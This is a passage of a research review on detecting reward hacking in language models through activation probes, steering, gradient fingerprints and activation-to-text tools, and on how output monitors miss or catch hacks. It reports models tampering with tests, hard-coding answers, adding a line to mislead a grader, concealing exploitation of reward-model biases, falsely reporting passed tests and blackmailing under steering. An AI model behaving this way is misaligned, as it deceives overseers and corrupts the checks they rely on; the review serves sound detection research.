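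In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction for a state that might lead to hacking, not for hacking itself. They had three models write 1,774 stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak. None of the stories involved hacking, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words or say how the task was going. The difference of means between the two sets of stories gives the direction, which they call task badness.

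They also removed from this direction the main ways activations vary across neutral dialogues, though this barely changed how well it sorted held-out stories. To check whether the direction simply tracked larger numbers, they showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The score rose with N, levelling off at around 10 failures, and did not rise comparably with M. The direction therefore responds to repeated failure and not simply to larger numbers.

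A LessWrong post, *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, uses 270 pairs of prompts that differ in whether a script or a person will grade the answer. To build a direction from these pairs, the researchers recorded Qwen3.6-27B's activations at the last token before its reply. A commenter pointed out that the pairs also differ in the grading criterion, since the script checks whether the answer is correct and the person rates how good it is. The commenter used 48 tasks to build a separate direction for each difference. The post's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the direction for machine against human graders and 0.76 with the one for correctness against quality. Its similarity to a direction for mentioning grading was zero, as expected, because both prompts in every pair mention grading.

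| Source of contrast | Used by | What it assumes | What else the direction may pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model fine-tuned to hack and a control | Wilhelm and colleagues | The two adapters differ mainly in hacking | Any other difference between the two sets of training data |
| Labelled hacking and honest passages from one model | Meek and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | The model already hacks, and the judge labels it correctly | Words and moments that tend to accompany hacks |
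| Everyday sentences about shortcuts | Wu and Tang | Reading about a shortcut resembles taking one | Disapproval, or rule-breaking in general |
| Stories of tasks going badly | Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Repeated failure makes hacking more likely | Failure that the model reports honestly |
| Prompts that differ in who grades | *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* | The tendency depends on the expected grader | What the grader rewards |

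The last three contrasts suit early warning best because researchers can build them before the model has hacked. They are also the most indirect, so each needs separate evidence that its direction is related to hacking.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can also take its input from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each token's activation as a combination of a few "features" and then reconstruct the activation from them. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, which researchers can identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Finding features this way doesn't require choosing positive and negative examples in advance.

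Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They found that a feature related to reinforcement learning, which they had taken from the model before this training, was active when the trained model exploited those biases.

Wilhelm and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer they monitored and used its features in place of the raw activations. They put the features on a common scale, compressed them into a smaller set of combinations that capture most of the variation, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They then averaged the probabilities over tokens and layers, and counted an answer as a hack if the average was at least 0.5. The compression mixes the features again, so the classifier is harder to interpret than the features. Using features also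 doesn't remove the problem of contrast, because the labels still come from the two adapters.

### From reading to steering

A projection shows that a direction goes along with hacking. To find out whether it influences what the model does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. The three usual ways, for a direction v̂ of length 1, are:

- **Addition:** h′ = h + αv̂
- **Ablation:** h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂
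- **Capping:** h′ = h − max(0, h · v̂ − τ)v̂

Adding the direction, scaled by α, shifts every activation by the same amount, and a negative α shifts activations away from the concept. Bajwa and Poesio choose the scale so that one unit of α covers the gap between the average negative and average positive activations. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues state α as a fraction of an activation's typical length, so values of α aren't directly comparable across papers.

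Ablation sets the score to exactly zero, but zero isn't necessarily a normal value. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to a direction for refusing requests. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the original direction moves the refusal from (4, 0) to about (1.23, −1.85), far from any of the examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation can produce activations that aren't meaningful within the model, and reports that some models then produce nonsense.

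Capping changes an activation only when its score exceeds a limit τ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced the method as a minimum on a direction for behaving like an AI assistant, whereas Meek and colleagues used it as a maximum on their hacking direction. The limit must be chosen as carefully as a probe's threshold. When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to natural-language tasks, they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new limits. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set in English also do not transfer to other languages.

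Any flaw in the contrast also affects steering. With the original direction from the example and a limit of 3.19, capping moves the average hack from (4, 3) to (2.5, 2). The model then talks less about tests and has less intention to exploit them, so if it stopped hacking, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Capping doesn't move the silent exploiter, at (0, 3), because it is below the limit.

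The direction that best detects a concept may steer the model poorly. For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio got their best detection on unfamiliar data from logistic regression, but the difference of means had more effect on the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For sycophancy, the difference of means detected best, but a logistic probe with attention pooling steered best. Detection of high stakes worked best at layer 20, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. One likely reason for these differences is that a classifier can rely on any trace of a concept in the activations, including traces that later layers never use.

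## Do probes detect hacking that the output does not show?

Instead of using a probe, a developer can give a model's finished code, and its written reasoning if there is any, to another language model and ask whether the rollout is a hack. This requires no access to the weights and no training data. A probe is therefore worth using only if it catches hacks that this method misses, or catches the same hacks sooner or at a lower cost.

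Most tests of probes can't show that probes catch hidden hacks, because the researchers decided which rollouts were hacks by examining the output. A hack that isn't visible in the output is labeled honest, so a probe that flags it is scored as giving a false positive.

### How much an output monitor catches

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, built the MALT dataset in 2025 to measure how well output monitors work. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents, based on 21 models, doing software and research tasks. In 103 of the transcripts, a model tried, unprompted, to get around the rules of its task. One agent was supposed to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, but it skipped the fine-tuning and submitted the original model.

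The monitors were language models that METR prompted to classify each transcript. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the transcripts that contained reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Letting the monitors read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions was crucial for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's actions, for example in its code, while sandbagging often does not.

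This argument is strong for hacks like deleted tests. MALT can't show whether it also holds for subtler hacks, because METR found its unprompted examples through keyword searches, unusual scores and automated screening, then reviewed each by hand. A hack that all three methods missed would not be in the dataset.

Output monitors do worse on some other tests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites a benchmark of code hacks by Deshpande and colleagues, on which the best model scored 63% when it could compare rollouts and 45% when it could not. It also cites a finding by Martin and Roger that leading monitors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The paper itself finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling hacks from honest failures, so the standard a probe has to beat rises as monitors improve.

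### Probes scored against a reading of the output

Wilhelm and colleagues trained probes to tell a hacking adapter from an ordinary one, then tested them on adapters not used in training. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were ordinary instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack, and the researchers compared its judgments with the probes' results.

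They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
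| 100% (the adapter used to train the probes) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

On the four mixtures, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. This is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks. If that share is p, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.95 when p is 90% and 0.10 when p is 5%. If the adapters hacked roughly in proportion to the share of hacks in their training data, the results for lightly contaminated adapters are more impressive than those for heavily contaminated ones.

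A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o's verdicts define what counts as a hack, so a developer who used GPT-4o would have caught every hack. The experiment shows that activations contain much of the information in the output, but it could not have shown that they contain anything the output lacks.

The probes' average score may be more useful than their individual classifications. The average rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data in all three models, although it levelled off at the higher shares in Qwen. A developer who receives a fine-tuned model from someone else could compare its average with a trusted version's to check for bad training data. The average also rose when the researchers asked lightly contaminated Llama and Falcon models to reason before answering. Reasoning may have increased hacking, or it may only have given the probes different text to score.

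Jiang and colleagues also took their labels from the output, but on a much larger scale and with stronger baselines. Qwen3-8B worked on competitive programming problems for up to three turns and saw the test results after each failed try. In one version it could edit the tests as well as its solution, and in the other the tests were read-only. Both prompts told the model to make the tests pass by any means. The read-only prompt added that a program which recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as a success. About a fifth of the rollouts took a shortcut, but since the prompts invited shortcuts, this rate reflects obedience as much as any propensity to hack.

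GPT-5.4 compared the original files with the final ones and labelled each attempt by whether it contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a hard-coded answer. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing attempts with shortcuts from attempts without them at the same problem.

| What the detector uses | All problems | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations recorded as the model writes | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
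| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Both together | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The file features include the number of test cases the model removed and whether the solution contains values copied from the visible tests. A small program can compute them in about a millisecond. Across all the problems, the file features did almost as well as the activations. They did better when the model could edit the tests, since comparing two versions of a test file is an easy way to spot tampering. The activations did better when the model could not edit the tests. The shortcuts in those cases are mostly code that treats certain inputs specially, which can take many forms, so a fixed list of features will probably miss some.

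The two kinds of evidence complement each other. A detector that combined them caught 99% of the hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest rollouts.

The prompted monitor's average is low because of the problems with editable tests. The monitor was Qwen3-8B, the same small model that wrote the hacks, and a stronger model would have done far better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged 107,035 earlier rollouts, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them. So the activations gave no sign of hacks that a good model reading the outputs would have missed.

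Their advantage was efficiency. Scoring the activations took about 3 milliseconds per rollout and no extra text, while the prompted Qwen3-8B took 36 milliseconds and 1,140 extra tokens. The researchers also tried a probe that needs a second pass through the model. They showed the model its final files, asked whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes" themselves, and recorded the activation at that answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.993 but took ten times as long as scoring the original activations. Saving time and tokens matters during training, when a run can produce millions of rollouts. Jiang and colleagues also used their detector's score as a penalty during training.

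### Failed hacks and unfinished ones

The detectors' performance depended far more on the training labels than on whether they used activations or files. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues' detectors recognised attempted shortcuts with AUROCs between 0.946 and 0.998 when trained on all attempts. The AUROCs fell to between 0.133 and 0.650 when the detectors were trained only on successful attempts, with all but one well below 0.5.

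This reversal comes from the training data. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training set fooled the grader, so labelling by success made about 97% of them negatives. A detector trained on those labels learns that a tampered test file usually means "not a hack". A detector that used only word frequencies in the final files made the same error, with an AUROC of 0.331, so activations aren't the cause. Where the tests were read-only, about four in five attempts succeeded, and the two ways of labelling gave much closer results.

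Activations do have one clear advantage over finished files, which is that they exist while the model is still writing. Jiang and colleagues applied their detector, without retraining it, to unfinished final turns:

| Share of the final turn written | All problems | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
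| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

Some of the early signal probably comes from previous turns, in which the model may already have tampered with the tests. That would help explain why the detector did so much better at the start when the tests were editable. A language model could also look for signs of hacking in the unfinished code, but at these points Jiang and colleagues compared their detector with the truthfulness probe, not with a language model reading the partial text. It is therefore unclear how much of the early signal was already visible in the text.

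### A hack that a string comparison catches

A probe adds nothing when the case is easy enough. In July 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18. The grader had a deliberate flaw that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

At first the model never found the flaw. The researcher then put the wrong but accepted number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example of copying it, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100%, and the model's true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

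A linear probe on the average activation over the answer separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But the model hacked by copying a number from the prompt, and a program that compared the answer with that number was right every time. The answer's numerical size alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because the flawed method produces larger numbers. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, which is close to guessing.

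That last figure is less damning than it looks because the model samples its answers partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a hack on one try and an honest sum on the next. A reading taken before the answer begins cannot distinguish those two outcomes, but it might still indicate how likely a hack is.

The researcher next tried to induce a hack that would justify a probe. The new grader rewarded only answers with at least four lines of working, but didn't check whether it was correct. The model could have written fake working and then copied the number. Instead it learned to do the sums, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91% while the hack rate stayed near zero.

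This experiment used one tiny model, one artificial task and a single training run in each condition, so it can't rule out disguised hacks in larger models. It does show that a near-perfect AUROC means little without a comparison. For coding, Jiang and colleagues compared activations with file features, which accounted for most of what the activations could detect.

### Hacks behind plausible reasoning

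To find out whether a model's internals reveal more than its text, researchers need labels that don't come from reading the text. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) got such labels in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained a model on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, and then replaced this hint with an incorrect one. They counted the original response as a hack if the model was right with the correct hint but wrong with the incorrect one, and as honest if it was right both times.

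In one of the researchers' examples, the model wrote a plausible derivation that reached the hinted answer, 6, without mentioning the hint. When they removed the hint, it answered 5. Someone who read only the first response would have had little reason to doubt it. The researchers labelled programming problems in the same way.

Their detector uses gradients, which measure how a model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. It works in four steps:

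1. Attach small adapters to the five layers that change the activations most, and calculate the gradient of the adapters' weights for the model's written reasoning.
2. Compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Have a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

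A response's score then depends on which of the two centres its fingerprint is closer to.

On the programming problems, the gradient method had an F1 of about 0.8. The method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give a rewarded answer, reached about 0.6, and a language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.1. On the maths problems, the gradient method worked from the earliest checkpoints, when the other two reached at most 0.53 and 0.43, respectively.

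The 0.1 is striking, but the reader was Qwen2.5-32B, which is far weaker than current models. It also had no labelled examples, whereas the gradient method had 32. Those labels came from reading the responses, so the text must have contained some clues. A gradient depends on the text as well as the model, so part of the method's success may come from differences in wording. Clustering a representation of the text alone, with the same 32 labels, would show how much.

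The labels have some errors too. A model that solved a problem honestly with the correct hint might by chance get it wrong with the swapped hint, and its first response would then count as a hack. But swapping the hint tests whether the answer depended on it, which a judge can't observe directly from the output. Agreement with these labels is therefore better evidence of detecting hidden hacking than agreement with GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, although it doesn't show that a linear probe on activations would work as well.

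The gradient method may work poorly as an early warning. It gets worse once more than 90% of responses are hacks, because its clustering tends to divide the responses more evenly than it should. The same would presumably happen when only a few responses are hacks, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Translating activations into words

A probe is trained to detect the behavior labeled in its training data, so it may miss hacks that differ from those examples. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a probe to detect invented facts in biographies. It caught 68% of the positives in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

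Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to read activations without choosing a concept in advance. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation and writes a short passage about it. The reconstructor takes only that passage and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

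‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The passage is the only link between the two parts, so the verbaliser can succeed only by putting information about the activation into words.

This objective does not require the words to make sense to a person. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and added a penalty that helps keep the passages readable. In early runs without the initial training on summaries, some passages became gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

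Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers used this method on transcripts from the model's training. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. It used a macro anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to the script. Its written output contained no explanation, but the passages generated from its activations described the extra line as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

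Anyone who read the script could have found the macro, so catching this hack did not require activations. Activations help determine whether the model was trying to deceive the grader or was just careless, which a developer would want to know when deciding how to respond.

A simpler experiment tested whether the model uses the information in such passages. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers, followed by a user's request for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the passages. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passage for one token of the prompt and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random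 change had less effect. Here too, the output was enough to show that something was wrong, but not why.

The method has also helped to uncover a motive that a model was trained to conceal. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented research about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases without admitting it. For example, the model would add chocolate to a recipe because, according to the invented research, reward models favor it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model. Without seeing the training data, the agent could use the autoencoder and conversations with the model to work out that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered a good deal, and passages from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

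Passages generated this way are often wrong about details. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

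To get around this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the method's results change sensibly when the situation does. They generated passages for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any passage referred to a test or benchmark. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the number of aware transcripts.

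Of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, the method counted two as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can evidently mistake discussing a test for believing one is in a test. It also missed some suspicions that the model stated outright. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the passages. One reason is that the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Generating a passage for every token would take a lot of compute, because each passage can be hundreds of tokens long.

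According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic is investing in such tools anyway because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they become more capable, so monitors that read text may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

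METR's finding on reward hacking may hold up better than that trend suggests, because its monitors hardly needed the agents' reasoning. A model that stops writing out its reasoning must still submit its code, which a monitor can check.

### When hacks are rare

Hacks were common in most of these tests, but a developer who wants an early warning has to find them while they are rare. If a share p of rollouts are hacks, and a detector has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of honest rollouts, the share of its flags that are correct is:

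r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If one rollout in 10,000 is a hack, a million rollouts contain 100 hacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest rollouts. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or about 0.9%.

METR's best monitors would do worse. If they performed as well on these rollouts as in METR's tests, about 0.2% of their flags would be correct at the threshold that flags 5% of benign transcripts.

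Jiang and colleagues' detector did better in a more realistic test. When they removed the permission to cheat from the prompt for read-only problems, the share of hacks fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000 rollouts. An earlier batch of 160 rollouts with a similar prompt contained none. With its threshold unchanged, the activation detector caught 73% of the 37 hacks and flagged about 0.1% of the honest rollouts, so most of its flags were correct. If one rollout in 10,000 were a hack, only about 7% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

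The false-positive rate was higher where the model could edit the tests. Removing the permission in that setting left the hack rate at about a fifth, and the same threshold, set to flag 1% of honest rollouts, flagged 3%.

If one rollout in 10,000 is a hack, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000, for half of its flags to be correct. To show that it meets this rate, a tester would have to run it on about 33,000 honest rollouts without a false alarm, by the rule of three. Jiang and colleagues' test with the neutral read-only prompt had 3,963 honest rollouts.

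Counting flags instead of checking each one doesn't avoid the problem. In the example above, the hacks raise the expected number of flags per million rollouts from 10,000 to 10,089, while random variation alone typically moves the count by around 100 in either direction. The developer would also need to know the false-positive rate to within about 1% of its value.

Reviewing the flags with a second monitor helps more. Suppose an output monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks every rollout that the probe flags. If its errors are independent of the probe's, 81 of the hacks and about 500 of the false alarms remain, and 14% of the final flags are correct. The gain would be smaller if both reacted to mentions of tests and graders, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

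A second monitor that reads only the output will also discard any hack that the output doesn't show, and catching those hacks was the main reason to use a probe. Keeping them requires a different kind of check, such as rerunning the task with the suspected loophole closed. Wang and colleagues' swapped hints work in much the same way. If the answer fails once the shortcut is gone, the model was probably relying on it, even if its reasoning looked convincing.

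## Do internal signals change before a hack within one run?

An agent stuck on a hard bug may submit dozens of honest fixes before it cheats. If its activations change during those attempts, a monitor could give a warning before the hack happens. In November 2026, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for such a change using their task badness direction, which they had built from stories that contained no hacking.

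### The turns before a hack

Their main test used Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of software bugs whose tests contradict each other, so no honest fix can pass. The instructions forbid changing the tests, and the right response is to report that the task can't be done. The researchers compared 48 runs in which the model cheated, 48 in which it did not, and 20 on solvable tasks. They aligned the cheating runs at the first edit to a test file, and the honest runs at the turn when cheating typically happened.

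The score for each turn is the projection onto the direction, averaged over the model's tokens and expressed as a percentage of an activation's typical length. Over the ten turns before a hack, the score rose from about 3.8% to 6.1%, while in runs without cheating it rose by 0.2 points. The two groups began to separate about five turns before the hack.

The researchers measured the rise within a single run by comparing the score in the last three turns before the hack with the score ten to twenty turns before it. The score rose in 85% of the cheating runs, and the size of the rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77.

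The level of the score was much less informative. At some point, 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated, so an alarm set at that level would falsely flag them.

Even 0.77 probably overestimates how well a live monitor would do. The researchers knew when each hack happened and measured the rise up to that turn. A monitor would have to check for a rise at every turn, so in a long run without a hack it would have dozens of chances to raise a false alarm.

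Some of the rise may also come from the model already considering the cheat. Directions for guilt, shame and remorse rose before hacks too, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. Task badness peaked in the turn after the first test edit, when the model was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone. A language model reading the transcript might also notice that the model was considering the cheat. The study does not compare the direction with such a reader, so we can't tell whether activations give an earlier warning than text.

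After the hack, the score fell to 0.8% by the last three turns, close to its level on solvable tasks. Honest runs were still at 5.6% when they ended. One would expect this difference if the direction tracks failure, because the hack gives the model a way to make the tests pass.

A low score after a hack doesn't mean the model won't hack again later in the run, though. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained loopholes. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, to find a loophole, but a model that had used one almost always did so again. Once a model has found a loophole that works, it may use it again without another string of failures.

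### Raising and lowering task badness

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then steered Qwen along the direction. On a task where the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs, they subtracted the direction at 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50% of an activation's typical length, and cheating fell to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%, respectively. On a second task, where the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs, adding the direction at 12.5% raised cheating to 75%, and adding it at 25% raised cheating to 87%.

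Subtracting other directions at the 25% dose had less effect on the first task:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | Unchanged |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The impossibility direction hardly did better than nostalgia, an emotion with no obvious connection to coding. So task badness probably doesn't work by making the model represent the task as possible. Task badness did better than desperation only at reducing cheating. When the researchers added the directions during the second task, desperation raised cheating to 83%, about as much as task badness did.

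At the 25% dose, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. When it did cheat, it did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. Because the number of submissions was limited, some runs counted as honest might have ended in cheating if they had continued.

At the 50% dose, the cheating stopped for a worse reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. The problem barely showed on standard benchmarks, where the model's score fell by 5.8 points on a set of maths problems and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The model also still solved the ordinary, solvable version of the coding task every time, since treating the tests as passed does no harm once they really have passed.

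All of these doses are much larger than the natural change, in which the score rises by about 2.3 points before a hack. The 25% dose is about ten times that rise. The smallest dose is about five times the rise, and on the first task it cut cheating only from 97% to 83%. The researchers conclude that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of natural hacking. They add that they steered at a single layer, which may understate the direction's role. It is generally hard to draw conclusions about an unsteered model from steering, and doses this large make it harder.

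### Where the pattern weakens

The researchers repeated the work on two other models, building a new direction for each from its own stories. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose similarly before hacks on ImpossibleBench, but the gap between cheating and honest runs was smaller.

The rise did not appear on CheatBench, where an agent has to write a business document, has every version rejected, and can copy a competitor's document. Gemma's cheating and honest runs differed only at the moment of the hack. In most of the cheating runs, Gemma opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, so failures had little time to build up.

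The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems with a forbidden function for getting the answer. Task badness was high throughout the hacking runs, but it was just as high in runs that failed honestly. It separated failure from success but did not predict which failing runs would turn into hacks. Qwen's score did rise before hacks on this kind of problem, but only five of its runs ended in a hack.

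Steering gave mixed results as well. The table shows the cheating rate at the largest dose tested in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Task badness subtracted | Task badness added | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ImpossibleBench | 42% | 20% | 56% | No significant change |
| Gemma, CheatBench | 35% | 32% | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS, forbidden function | 18.7% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 18.7% and 0.7% |

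None of the changes on CheatBench is statistically significant. In GPT-OSS, subtracting task badness cut hacking sharply, but one of the two random directions cut it further. That random direction tripled the length of the model's output and led it to solve 60% of the problems honestly. The reduction in GPT-OSS does not count as specific to task badness under a rule the researchers registered in advance.

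Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that CheatBench gave a different result because its instructions don't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file. On this view, task badness matters only when the model represents its action as cheating. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, a monitor based on this direction would miss hacks that the model represents as legitimate, such as those by Beigi and colleagues' model at step 40, when it described its always-equal object as a correct solution.

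### Desperation in Claude

The method of building a direction from stories comes from *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then derived a direction in the same model for each emotion.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised reward hacking from 5% to 70%. The same steering also raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. Steering the other way reduced blackmail to zero, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026).

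Steering the model towards desperation increased hacking, but the model did not sound desperate when it hacked. Steering it away from calm also increased hacking, but the output contained capitalised interjections and openly stated the intention to cheat. Peiris (2026) notes this contrast in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. A monitor that looked for distress in the text would catch only the hacks that came from steering away from calm.

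When a model isn't steered, its desperation can also show in its text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, describes a transcript in which a tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The desperation score rose gradually, while the model wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". The transcript ended with the model drafting an apology for being unable to answer, so a high score does not always lead to a false answer.

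In another transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The desperation score rose through the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled on proving only a trivial case. It jumped again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. The scores for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented its proof, which was wrong. The system card says that such rises came before reward hacking "in some cases", but doesn't say how often they came before honest failure.

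Evidence from smaller models adds little about hacking. *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open models have emotion directions that run from positive to negative much as Claude's do. This supports the existence of the directions but doesn't show that they can warn of a hack. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) reports that, in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the message that shifted activations most was not the one that led to the most shortcuts, though the message that led to the most shortcuts openly permitted them.

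### What the desperation direction measures

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these directions represent emotions. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as it lasts. Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable change in Claude, and think the directions represent the concept of each emotion. For predicting hacks, what the directions are called matters less than whether their scores rise before the hack.

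Peiris's more practical objection is that the direction might track the model's situation, such as having run out of legitimate options, and look like desperation because people describe such situations in emotional language. The failed proof fits this explanation, because the desperation signal fell as soon as the model had a way to proceed, even though it had proved nothing of value.

Peiris also argues that a model driven by desperation should sound desperate, but this is less convincing because an internal state could change a model's decisions without changing its tone.

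The two accounts have different implications for monitoring. If the situation drives hacking, monitoring emotion directions will miss any dangerous situation that people don't usually describe in emotional terms. Peiris suggests recording sparse autoencoder features related to reward hacking in the transcripts where Anthropic measured desperation. If those features become active before or as desperation rises, desperation is probably a by-product of the situation and not the cause of the hack.

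In an experiment that bears on this dispute, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a part that 53 emotion directions can account for and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part, scaled up to the same dose, cut Qwen's cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. This favours the emotional account, but not decisively. The emotional part probably contains information about situations too, because emotion directions also come from stories, in which characters who feel desperate are usually in desperate situations.

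On either account, low distress does not indicate that a model is safe. Peiris notes that in other experiments in the Mythos Preview system card, steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards negative emotions made them less common.

### The value axis

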